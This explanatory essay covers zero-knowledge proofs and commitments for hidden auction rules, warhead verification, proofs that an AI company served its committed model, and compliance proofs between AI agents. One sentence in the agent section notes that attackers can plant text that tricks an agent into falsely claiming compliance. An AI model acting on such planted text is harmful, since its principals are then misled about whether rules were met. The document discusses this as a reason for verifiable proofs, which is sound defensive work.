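The poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wanted to find out how much his publisher valued a new poem. He gave his lawyer a sealed price and asked the publisher for a bid. If the bid was at least as high as the sealed price, the publisher would get the poem and pay the sealed price. If it was lower, there would be no deal. The bid decided only whether the sale went ahead, so the publisher had no reason to bid anything but the poem's full value to him. However, the lawyer told the publisher the sealed price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much. The leak cost Goethe no money, since the publisher would have paid the sealed price anyway, but Goethe could no longer learn from the bid how much the publisher valued the poem.

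The lawyer was supposed to keep the price secret and to stop Goethe from changing it after seeing the bid. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski ask whether cryptography can do both jobs in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (2023; revised in June 2026 as *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*). Here the rule itself is secret, unlike in the Danish beet auction, where the farmers' bids were secret but everyone knew the rule for setting the price.

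### What publishing a rule achieves

A designer usually makes a strategic commitment to a rule by publishing it. The players can then check in advance that the rule treats them acceptably, and afterwards that the outcome follows from it. But a published rule can also reveal the designer's secrets. For example, a monopolist bases its price on its costs and on what it believes buyers will pay, so a buyer who knows those beliefs can work out the costs from the price.

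The designer could seal the rule in a digital envelope and open it at the end. That would stop her from changing it, but the players could not check it before reporting their types, and they would learn all of it afterwards. Revealing some trade secrets can do damage even years later.

Players don't need to see a rule to know how to respond to it. It is enough for them to know that it is incentive compatible, so that nobody gains by misreporting, and individually rational, which means that nobody who reports honestly can expect to lose by taking part. Canetti and colleagues use a strict form of incentive compatibility, in which honesty is best whatever the other players report. Their protocol has five steps:

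1. A public source draws a random string.
2. The designer publishes a commitment to the rule, with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has both properties.
3. The players publicly report their types.
4. The public source draws more random bits, if the rule needs them.
5. The designer announces the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden rule produces it from those reports and random bits.

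The players only send their reports, as they would under a published rule. This avoids the difficulty with protocols for private advice, where the players exchange many messages and may gain by quitting or revealing what they have received.

Canetti and colleagues set four requirements. They depend on two numbers that the users choose: B, the number of computing steps available to a cheater, and ε, the probability of successful cheating that the users will tolerate.

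- Implementing: if the designer follows the instructions, the hidden rule determines the outcome and every check passes.
- Committing: the designer's first message fixes some incentive compatible and individually rational rule M. Let t be the players' reports, r the random bits and x the announced outcome. Whatever the designer does within B steps,

$$\Pr[\text{every check passes and } x\neq M(t,r)]\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

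- Hiding: take any two rules that have the proven properties. No program that runs for at most B steps can tell from the first message which one the designer chose, except with an advantage of at most ε. The same is true at the end if both rules would have produced the announced outcome.
- Computationally unobtrusive: honest participants do only slightly more work than they would with a published rule. As B and 1/ε grow, their work grows more slowly than any fixed power of either.

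The second requirement applies even to a designer who never wrote down a rule and runs a program that produces convincing messages. If the messages pass the checks, then except with probability ε, the outcome matches that of some acceptable rule fixed before the reports came in.

The main theorem states that protocols meeting all four requirements exist, under standard assumptions about which computing problems are hard. It covers any rule within chosen limits on description length, running time and the length of the proof of its properties. For example, an education authority could hide which of several well-known procedures it uses to match students to schools.

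As with Alice's sealed envelope, nothing forces the designer to announce an outcome. If she refuses, all the players will see that she has broken her word, but any penalty has to come from a court, a forfeited deposit or damage to her reputation.

### A hidden price in small numbers

The simplest case is a seller with one item and a secret price. Suppose the price is a whole number from 0 to 7, which fits in three bits. The arithmetic wraps round at 23, and the seller uses powers of 2 and 3.

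| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Power of 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 1 |

Both rows contain the same eleven numbers in a different order, and each row repeats after the eleventh power. A number's logarithm is the exponent that produces it from a given base, so the logarithm of 12 is 10 to base 2 and 4 to base 3. With very large numbers, raising to a power is still quick, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to find a logarithm.

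To commit to a bit, the seller picks a random secret exponent and raises 2 to that power if the bit is 0, or 3 if it is 1. She then publishes the remainder after dividing the result by 23. Her price is 5, which is 101 in binary, and her exponents are 4, 7 and 2, so she publishes 12, 13 and 9, the remainders of 3⁴, 2⁷ and 3².

The buyer learns nothing about the price from these numbers. He sees 12, which could be 3⁴ or 2¹⁰, and because the exponent was random, both are equally likely. But a seller who knows the logarithm of 12 to base 3 can open it only as a 1, assuming for now that she can't find its logarithm to base 2.

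The buyer now reports what the item is worth to him. If he reports 6, the sale goes ahead, and the seller reveals the price and the three exponents. The buyer checks them and pays 5.

If he reports 2, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that her price is at least 3 without revealing it. In binary, 3 is 011. A three-bit number is at least 011 exactly when both of these statements are true:

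- The first bit or the second bit is 1.
- The first bit or the third bit is 1.

The seller therefore proves that she knows the base-3 logarithm of at least one of 12 and 13, and of at least one of 12 and 9. Every price from 3 to 7 satisfies both statements, while 0, 1 and 2 each fail at least one. The buyer already knew from the refusal that the price was at least 3, and the proofs don't help him narrow it down further.

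### Proving knowledge of one logarithm out of two

For these proofs, Canetti and colleagues use a 1994 procedure by Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers. That procedure builds on Schnorr's earlier method for proving knowledge of a single logarithm.

Suppose the seller only wants to prove that she knows the base-3 logarithm of 12, which is 4. She picks a random number, say 6, and sends 3⁶, which is 16. The buyer replies with a random challenge, say 5. The seller multiplies the challenge by her logarithm and adds her random number to get 5 × 4 + 6 = 26. Exponents wrap round at 11, so she sends 4. The buyer checks that 3⁴ equals 16 × 12⁵, and both are 12. The random 6 hides the logarithm in her answer.

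If a seller could answer two different challenges after the same first message, she could work out the logarithm from her two answers. A seller who doesn't know the logarithm can therefore prepare for only one challenge. But if she knew the challenge before sending her first message, she could choose her answer and then calculate a first message to match.

The procedure for two numbers lets her do this for one of them, here 13, so she does not need to know its base-3 logarithm. She chooses 3 as the challenge for 13 and 7 as the answer, and calculates that the matching first message is 4, because 4 × 13³ and 3⁷ both come to 2. For 12 she sends 16 as before. The buyer then sends a single number, say 8, and the two challenges must add up to it. Since the challenge for 13 is already 3, the one for 12 has to be 5, and she can answer that honestly.

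The buyer sees two challenges that add up to 8 and two answers that pass the check. He can't tell which challenge and answer the seller prepared in advance. A seller who knew neither logarithm would have to guess the buyer's number beforehand, and her chance of guessing right is 1 in 11 here and negligible with large numbers.

In practice, the seller can also calculate the challenge herself by running her earlier messages through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The buyer then doesn't have to send anything after his report.

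### Why the numbers must be large

With numbers this small, the seller can cheat by looking at the table. Since 3 is 2⁸, 3⁴ is 2³², which wraps round to 2¹⁰. She can therefore reopen her first bit as a 0 by giving the exponent 10, which lowers her price from 5 to 1. She would profit more by reopening the second bit. Since 13 is also 3⁵, she can reopen that bit as a 1 and raise the price to 7. A buyer who had reported 7 would then pay 7 instead of 5.

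Real systems prevent this by using numbers hundreds of digits long, or other mathematical structures in which logarithms are just as hard to find. The relation between the two bases still exists, but the seller can't find it. She must not choose the bases herself, because she could pick the second as a known power of the first. The public source in step 1 prevents this. Canetti and colleagues mention several such sources, including Blum's coin toss and public data that no participant can manipulate. (Organised crime in New York used public data to draw the numbers for its illegal lottery in the 1960s.)

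The hidden-price protocol needs so little computing that a smartwatch could run it. Few buyers would check the equations themselves. Canetti and colleagues expect buyers to rely on audited software, as people do when a web browser encrypts their messages. The software company would never see the price, but buyers would have to trust its code.

The same method works for a second-price auction with a hidden reserve. Suppose the reserve is 5. If the two highest bids are 7 and 3, the winner pays 5 and the seller reveals the reserve. If they are 7 and 6, the winner pays 6 and the seller proves only that the reserve is at most 6. If they are 4 and 3, the seller proves that the reserve is above 4 and keeps the item.

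### Proving that honesty pays

A single hidden price needs no extra proof of incentive compatibility, because any such price gives the buyer a reason to be honest. Other rules can give the buyer a reason to lie. In the next example from Canetti and colleagues, the seller sets a price a for a 50% chance of getting the item and a second price b for raising that chance to 100%. Let v be the value the buyer reports.

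- If v/2 is less than a, the buyer gets nothing and pays nothing.
- If v/2 is at least a but less than b, he pays a and gets the item with probability 1/2.
- If v/2 is at least a and at least b, he pays a + b and gets the item for certain.

This rule is incentive compatible exactly when a is no greater than b. Suppose a is 1, b is 3, and the item is worth 5 to the buyer. Each half of the chance is worth 2 1/2 to him, so he wants the first half but not the second. An honest report gets him just that, with an average gain of 1 1/2. If he reported 6 instead, he would get the item for 4 and gain only 1.

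If the prices are swapped, so that a is 3 and b is 1, an honest report of 5 gets the buyer nothing, because the first half by itself is worth 2 1/2 to him and costs 3. A false report of 6 gets him both halves for 4, a gain of 1.

The seller therefore has to prove that one hidden number, a, is no greater than another, b. For each position in the two binary numbers, she proves that at least one of three things is true: a has a 0 there, b has a 1 there, or at some earlier position a has a 0 and b has a 1. If a = 001 and b = 011, the first two positions meet this condition because a has a 0 in each, and the third meets it because b has a 1 there. This amounts to proving that she knows either a particular logarithm or both logarithms in a particular pair. Canetti and colleagues extended the 1994 procedure to cover statements of this form.

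If the buyer gets the item for certain, he learns that a and b add up to 4 but not what each one is. The seller proves that the total is correct by also committing to the carries in the binary addition and proving separately that each column is added correctly. Any computation breaks down into small steps on bits, so a designer can use the same approach for other rules and properties.

Some evidence suggests that people will act on such an assurance without seeing the rule. Canetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov with a procedure for matching people to places. Participants reported honestly more often when they were only told that honesty was their best strategy than when they also received a description of the procedure. But they were relying on the experimenters' word, and might respond differently to a cryptographic proof.

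A proof of incentive compatibility also doesn't show that the rule is a good deal for the buyer. A seller with a hidden price of 7 can prove the same properties as one with a hidden price of 1. A buyer who has to choose between two sellers in advance would need to know more, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### A lottery with hidden odds

In the single-price example, the buyer learns the price whenever he buys the item. The seller can avoid this by charging him a random amount. If the price is 5, the buyer pays 8 with probability 5/8 and nothing otherwise, so he pays 5 on average. He sees only whether he pays 8 or 0, so he needs proof that the seller ran the lottery fairly with the odds she had committed to.

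1. The seller picks a random number from 0 to 7, say 6, or 110 in binary. She commits to each bit and to its opposite, and proves that each pair contains one 0 and one 1.
2. The buyer picks his own random number, say 5, or 101, and sends it to her.
3. Wherever the buyer's number has a 1, they use the commitment to the opposite bit. This turns 110 into 011, which is 3.
4. The buyer pays 8 if the result is below the price and nothing otherwise. The seller proves which is the case without revealing either number. Here 3 is below 5, so he pays.

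The seller fixes her number before she sees the buyer's, and the buyer chooses his without knowing hers, so neither can steer the result. Exactly five of the eight possible results are below the price, which gives the right odds. The seller learns the result before she announces it, so she could break off the protocol if the buyer was about to pay nothing, but he would see that she had.

Canetti and colleagues point out that random charges don't change the incentives. This holds for buyers who care only about their average payment, but a buyer who values the item at 6 might reasonably refuse a five-in-eight chance of paying 8 for it.

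### Private advice from a hidden distribution

In the list protocol for Chicken, both players must know the list of action pairs before they draw from it. An earlier version of the work by Canetti and colleagues describes an extension in which only a principal, who organises the game for the players, knows the distribution. The principal commits to the distribution and proves in zero knowledge that it satisfies the correlated-equilibrium inequality, so every player does best to obey the recommendations. The principal also proves that the recommendations come from an honest random draw.

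A player in Chicken could then follow the mediator's advice with confidence without knowing whether the distribution favours the other player. But a proof of obedience doesn't show that the advice is good, because the harmful mediator's draw also satisfies the inequality and leaves both players worse off than a public coin would. Before agreeing to take part, the players could therefore ask for a further proof that each player's average payoff will be at least as high as with the coin.

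The proofs prevent the principal from rigging the draw or giving advice that players would want to disobey. But like the mediator, the principal still knows everyone's recommendations and can leak them to one player at the other's expense.

### Auctioneers who cheat

The hidden-price protocol guards against a seller who changes the rule. In research on credible auctions, the rule is known, and the question is whether the auctioneer will follow it. Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't profit by deviating from the rule in a way that bidders wouldn't notice. In their model, each bidder communicates only with the auctioneer.

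A sealed-bid second-price auction is not credible, because the auctioneer can lie about the other bids. If the bids are 7 and 3, the winner should pay 3, but the auctioneer can claim that another bidder bid 6. This lie is useless in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, but bidders then have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. An ascending auction is credible and rewards honest bidding, but it takes many rounds. Akbarpour and Li proved that no auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue can be credible, reward honest bidding whatever the others do, and finish after a single sealed bid from each bidder.

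Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) used commitment schemes to shorten the process to two rounds. Bidders first commit to their bids and then open them. Commitments alone are not enough, because the auctioneer could submit sealed fake bids of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, wait for the real bidder to reveal a 7, and open only the 6. Every bidder therefore pays a deposit and loses it if its bid stays sealed. Ferreira and Weinberg proved that this makes the auction credible under certain assumptions about how the bidders' values are distributed.

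The two approaches deal with different kinds of fraud. In the protocol from Canetti and colleagues, everyone sees the reports, and the final proof shows that the outcome was computed from them, so the seller can't lie about a bid or invent a reserve price afterwards. Canetti and colleagues mention a claim from an antitrust lawsuit that Google adjusted reserve prices in its auctions. But the proof does not show that each bid came from a real buyer, so a seller who sees the bids arrive one by one can add a fake one just below the highest. A fake bid she makes before seeing the others does less harm, since it works like another reserve price.

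Canetti and colleagues also describe a version in which the seller tells each bidder only their own result and proves that the result follows from the hidden rule.

### What a quantum computer would break

A large enough quantum computer could find logarithms using a method that Peter Shor published in the 1990s. A seller with such a computer could open every commitment either way, as she can with the small table. She could also prove false statements, such as that a price of 1 is at least 3, because she would know the logarithm of every number to both bases.

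The buyer still could not discover the price. He could find that 12 is both 3⁴ and 2¹⁰, but could not tell which the seller had used. The proofs would not help him either, since they look the same whichever logarithm she knew. The secret is therefore safe forever, and only the binding is at risk.

This suits a hidden price well, because the binding only has to last until the sale is over. A quantum computer built ten years later would not help the seller change a past sale, although old commitments would no longer be good evidence in a dispute. The general theorem gives a weaker guarantee of secrecy, which holds only against players with limited computing power.

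Public-key encryption has the opposite weakness. Someone can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it once the necessary computer exists, a threat that an interview published by AIwire (2024) calls "harvest-now-decrypt-later". In the list protocol for Chicken, the Chooser could keep the encrypted first column and read it years later, but that would do no harm because the game would be over. A farmer's sugar beet bids might stay sensitive for longer. Anyone who had recorded the encrypted shares sent to all three servers could later break the encryption and reconstruct the bids.

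*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out how NIST, the US standards agency, plans to replace algorithms that quantum computers could break.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Canetti and colleagues list four sets of assumptions, any of which is enough for their general theorem. Three depend on factoring or on problems related to logarithms, and would fail against a quantum computer. Researchers hope that protocols based on the fourth, called learning with errors, can withstand one. The problem is to find secret numbers from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 4 and 7, and arithmetic wraps round at 23. Twice the first plus three times the second is 29, or 6 after wrapping round, but the published result might be 7. School algebra could solve the equations if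 there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method for solving them with errors and hundreds of unknowns.

The problem is closely related to finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Many practical systems save space and time by using structured lattices, in which the coefficients of the equations follow a repeating algebraic pattern. Unstructured lattices are less efficient, but without such a pattern they give an attacker less to exploit. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had already argued that experts no longer trusted ideal lattices, one type of structured lattice, as a foundation for security.

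On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, explains that the attack takes quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, so it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than an exponential.

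The attack does not make it practical to break the current standards. The group estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two NIST standards that use such lattices, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The theoretical speed-up doesn't carry over partly because the attack gains its advantage as n grows, while these standards keep n at 256 and increase security by adding components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. However, the Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve soon, and recommends combining systems that rest on different mathematical foundations and making each one easy to replace.

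For hidden rules, the results on unstructured lattices matter more, because plain learning with errors belongs to that family. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured systems, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The assumption that could protect the general theorem from quantum computers has therefore had more support since November. A designer who switched to structured lattices for speed would be relying on the kind that the new attack exploits.

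NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to adopt the standards faster.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies issued a joint statement about a separate set of findings, which several AI companies had disclosed to them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the statement as saying that the findings affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against confusing these findings with the published lattice papers, and notes that the government has not said which systems they affect. Until it does, someone who wants to commit to a hidden rule can't tell whether the findings cast doubt on the assumption behind the commitment.

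## Can a party prove that it complied without handing over its secrets?

To show that it obeyed a contract or a treaty, a party usually has to prove that its secret records comply with a public rule. This is the reverse of the hidden-price auction, where the rule is secret and everyone can see the bids. A trusted auditor can read the records and report only whether they comply. Commitment schemes and zero-knowledge proofs can do part of the auditor's job without anyone else seeing the records.

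### Committing first and proving later

Suppose a broker has promised never to place an order above $10 million and does not want to reveal the size of its orders. It can prove in four steps that it kept the promise.

1. Someone other than the broker publishes the rule. This settles what the proof has to show and stops the broker from choosing a looser rule later.
2. The broker commits to the size of each order as it places it. After that, it can't change the figure.
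3. An auditor asks for a proof and sends a fresh random number. The broker has to build this number into the proof, so it can't reuse an old one.
4. The broker proves in zero knowledge that every order it committed to is at most $10 million. The auditor learns nothing else about the sizes.

The commitment has to come before the request. A broker that committed only when the auditor called could invent a clean set of records.

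The broker can commit to many records with one short value. It seals each record, hashes the sealed values in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one value is left. This structure is a Merkle tree. With about a million records, the broker needs only 20 further hashes to show that a particular record belongs to the tree.

The auditor can also decide what to ask after the party has committed to its data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which an AI developer commits to its training data and its model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed data and model, such as a count of the training articles from one publisher. The developer then proves that its answer is correct.

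These steps don't show that the committed records were true in the first place. Weapons inspectors face the same difficulty with physical objects.

### Comparing two warheads without recording either

Past nuclear treaties such as New START relied on checking missiles and bombers, not the warheads themselves. Under a treaty that limited warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object due for dismantling was a real warhead, without learning its design. Engineers have proposed machines that measure the object and display only a green or red light. But the owner may fear that the machine leaks the measurements, and the inspectors may fear that it shows green for any object.

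In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a comparison in which nobody records the secret measurements. They had explained the idea with marbles two years earlier, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags of 40 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without revealing it. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.

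If those two buckets started with 613 marbles each, Bob counts 653 in both. He can't work out that each bag held 40 because he doesn't know the starting number. If the bags held 40 and 37, Alice would need a pair of buckets that differed by three to make the totals match, and Bob would leave that pair uninspected only one time in ten.

For a warhead, a beam of neutrons takes the place of the marbles. Some materials let more neutrons through than others, so a grid of detectors behind the warhead would normally record a picture of its design. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* describes how to avoid this. The inspector compares each item with a reference warhead, which both sides take from a randomly chosen deployment site. The two sides agree on a total, say 1,000, which is roughly what a detector would count with nothing in the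 beam.

The owner knows the warhead's design and can predict every detector reading. It prepares two detectors for each position. Where a genuine warhead would add 300 counts, the owner secretly preloads both detectors with 700, to bring the total to 1,000. The inspector then chooses which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test. If both objects are genuine, every detector finishes at about 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted before the measurement.

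Suppose the item is a fake that adds 450 counts at this position. The owner could try to disguise it by preloading one of the two detectors with 550 counts.

| | Detector preloaded with 700 | Detector preloaded with 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead adds 300 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Fake adds 450 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

The disguise works only if the inspector happens to put the altered detector behind the fake, and there is a 1 in 2 chance of that. If the inspector repeats the test ten times with new detectors, the owner's chance of passing every time is less than 1 in 1,000.

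The inspector also has to learn nothing from the random variation in the counts. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If the preload were exactly 700 every time, the total would have a standard deviation of about 17, the same as a count averaging 300. An inspector who saw many totals could deduce the 300 from this spread. The preload therefore has to follow a Poisson distribution too, so that the total has a standard deviation of about 32, like any neutron count averaging 1,000.

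The detectors contain tiny superheated droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They have no electronics that either side could tamper with, and an opaque cover hides the preload until the measurement is over. In a simulation, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten in a test object with lead. With the test set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine items, they found that 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep the chance of missing the substitution below 1%.

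### What the experiments found

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under a cover. When the patterns matched, the readings were flat apart from the expected noise. The test clearly exposed three mismatches: a mirror-image pattern, a pattern with an extra steel cube, and a pattern with a steel cube missing. It was less decisive when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine item would give a result like that about 1.3% of the time, so the two sides would need to repeat the test or agree on a stricter limit.

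They also worked out the owner's best way to cheat. Suppose there are ten objects, of which only the reference is genuine, and the owner prepares nine sets of detectors to suit the fakes. The inspector has a 10% chance of assigning the one honest set to the reference. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which might have, say, a 10% chance of going unnoticed. The owner's chance of escaping detection is therefore 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%. A second round reduces it to under 4%.

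The original method can't by itself distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes, as Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) note in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. They instead used a beam of photons, some of which have energies that only particular isotopes absorb. The beam passes through the object and then hits a foil whose composition the owner keeps secret. In their experiment, this distinguished depleted uranium from lead. But the inspector sees a disguised measurement instead of a flat one, so the method is not strictly zero-knowledge.

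*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out a more basic limit. A matching result shows that the objects are alike, but they could all be empty containers. The inspectors need some other reason to trust the reference warhead, such as having seen it come off a deployed missile and guarded it ever since. An honest mistake can also expose the owner's secrets. If the beam failed to switch on, the detectors would show only the preload, from which the inspector could reconstruct the picture of the warhead.

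A later design from Sandia National Laboratories has no preload. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single detector surrounded by a rotating mask. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the other half is solid, so the mask uncovers part of one object whenever it blocks the same part of the other. The detector's count stays constant if the objects are identical. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) found in twenty laboratory trials that mismatched objects set off the alarm about as often as their model predicted (*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*).

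In August 2025, the researchers took this equipment to Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, and measured two warhead-like assemblies that contained no explosives. Marleau (2025) reports in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* that the data demonstrated both a match and a mismatch. Even this version needs at least one comparison with an object the inspectors already trust.

### Turning a neural network into equations

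A customer of an AI company can't see which model answered a question, and the company may have used a cheaper one than it advertised. Publishing the model would help settle this, but its weights, the numbers that training produced, are a valuable trade secret. The company can instead commit to the weights and prove that the committed model produced the answer.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The company converts the model's calculations to whole numbers, then expresses every step as an equation. Most steps multiply a row of numbers by a column and add up the results. A procedure called sumcheck lets the customer's software check the total without repeating the whole calculation.

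Suppose the row is (2, 5), the column is (3, 1), and the company claims that the total is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11.

1. Each pair of numbers defines a line, with the first number as its value at 0 and the second as its value at 1. The lines are a(x) = 2 + 3x and b(x) = 3 − 2x.
2. The company multiplies them and sends g(x) = 6 + 5x − 6x². The software checks that g(0) + g(1) is 6 + 5, or 11.
3. The software picks a random number, say 4, and calculates that g(4) is −70.
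4. The company uses its commitments to prove that a(4) is 14 and b(4) is −5. Their product is also −70, so the claim passes.

If the company claimed a total of 12, it would have to send a different curve in step 2. That curve could meet the correct one at no more than two points, so checking a point chosen at random from a very large range would almost certainly reveal the mismatch. Each round halves the number of terms, so a row of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. Values such as a(4) reveal a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version has to hide those values too.

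Some operations, such as exponentials, take many equations to express. For these, the company commits to a table of all valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

### What a proof about a model shows, and what it costs

A proof of inference shows that the model a company committed to produced a particular output from a particular input. If the weights are public, anyone can check which model the commitment belongs to. If they are secret, the customer learns only that the company used the committed model, which is useful if an auditor has already tested it.

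The table gives some of the best results for language models, along with those for zkLLM, a 2024 system. A token is a word or part of a word. The figures for Sable and FlashProve come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), and the rest from Xia and colleagues. Comparisons are rough because the hardware and the exact statements being proved differ.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving speed | Proof size |
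|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 tokens per second, in batches | 18.8 MB |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, and the proof costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. It requires a version of the model that uses exact whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary models round their calculations, and the results can vary with how the hardware groups the work. On a standard collection of text, the whole-number version's top choice for the next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the company must serve that version to its customers.

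The exact claim being proved also matters. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply and the rule for when to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. FlashProve can also check a whole reply against a looser standard, but a reply that the company has cut short still passes.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and therefore recommends the current version for public models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this kind of limit by using fresh randomness to hide everything in a proof that depends on the weights.

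A company can save much more time by letting a verifier spot-check its calculation instead of proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the company commit to all the intermediate values and reveal only those along a path through the network. In the paper's measurements, a zkLLM proof about a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds, while the paper's own method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit and far less to open each value. But a spot check can miss a small change to the calculation, and this one also reveals some of the model's weights.

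Proofs of training are further behind. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Their fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters. But such proofs can enforce detailed rules. The proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) fails if the developer uses a forbidden piece of data, skips an update or exceeds a quota.

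Another approach is to test the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, committing takes about half an hour and the proof takes about 131 seconds, however long the training took. The auditor can't tell from the score what data the developer used or how much computing the training needed.

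### Checking an agreement on AI development

Governments that agreed to limit AI training could use proofs of this kind to check each other's training runs without seeing the models. Each developer would commit to its data, intermediate models and computing records, and prove that they met the agreed limits. A developer is unlikely to accept a check that doubles the cost of its largest project, so the proofs would have to add only a few per cent.

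Current methods are far from that. Proving fine-tuning takes a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning itself. If the same ratio held for training, proving a 100-day run would occupy the same hardware for about 270 years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes verifiable claims about a model's data, constraints and computing as a longer-term goal that researchers are only beginning to prototype.

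Checking a random sample of steps would take less time. Suppose a developer commits to every step and 1% of the steps break the rules. An inspector who picks 300 steps at random has a 95% chance of including at least one that breaks them. At four minutes each, the proofs would take 20 hours. Steps in a frontier training run are much larger than those in the fine-tuning experiments, so proving them would take longer. The sample would also probably miss a developer that broke the rules only once or twice.

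### Proofs between AI agents

Proving simple facts takes much less computation. AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools and other agents, often have to show each other that a figure is within some limit. Gopalakrishna (2026) notes in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* that agents currently either send the raw data or just state that they comply. Sending the data reveals more than necessary. An unproven statement is unreliable because an attacker can plant text that tricks the agent into making a false one.

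Gopalakrishna built a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million cap without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. A governance team signs the rule, so a compromised agent can't replace it with a looser one. A small program that contains no language model checks the proof.

The system uses commitments that anyone can subtract from one another. Suppose the cap is 5 and the order is 4, and take the earlier table of powers, where results wrap round at 23 and exponents at 11. The agent picks a secret exponent, which here also happens to be 4, and publishes 2⁴ × 3⁴, which wraps round to 8. The checker divides 2⁵ by 8 in the same arithmetic and gets 4. This is a commitment to 1, the room left under the cap, but the checker knows neither the 1 nor the order.

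The agent then proves that both committed numbers, the order and the remaining room, lie between 0 and 7. If the order were 7, the remaining room would be −2, which wraps round to 9, so the proof would fail.

On one ordinary processor core, proving that a 32-bit number lies in the allowed range took 6.2 milliseconds, and checking the proof took 1 millisecond. The proof was 608 bytes. A cap requires proving two such statements, so it should take about twice as long. A simpler version that proves each bit separately, as in the hidden-price protocol, took about three quarters of a second and used 28 kB for one statement. The system also rejected altered proofs, old proofs attached to new orders, and rules without a valid signature.

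Gopalakrishna considers source integrity the main weakness. The proof concerns the number the agent committed to, and nothing in the mathematics connects that number to the actual order. An agent with a $12.5 million order could commit to $7.35 million instead and still produce a valid proof.

He proposes having secure hardware certify the program that read the figure, and tying that certification to the proof so that nobody can swap either one. He tested this only with a hardware stand-in that provides no security. Real hardware would also need a protected connection to the original database, because a genuine program can still receive false data.

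### Orders that never reach the log

A party can cheat by omitting a record as well as by falsifying one. Suppose the broker from the first example commits to 200 orders, all below $10 million, then places a $12.5 million order by telephone and doesn't log it. The broker can still produce a valid proof that no order in the log breaks the rule, even though it has broken its promise.

If each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, an auditor can detect later changes to the log, but can't tell whether the broker left out an entry from the start.

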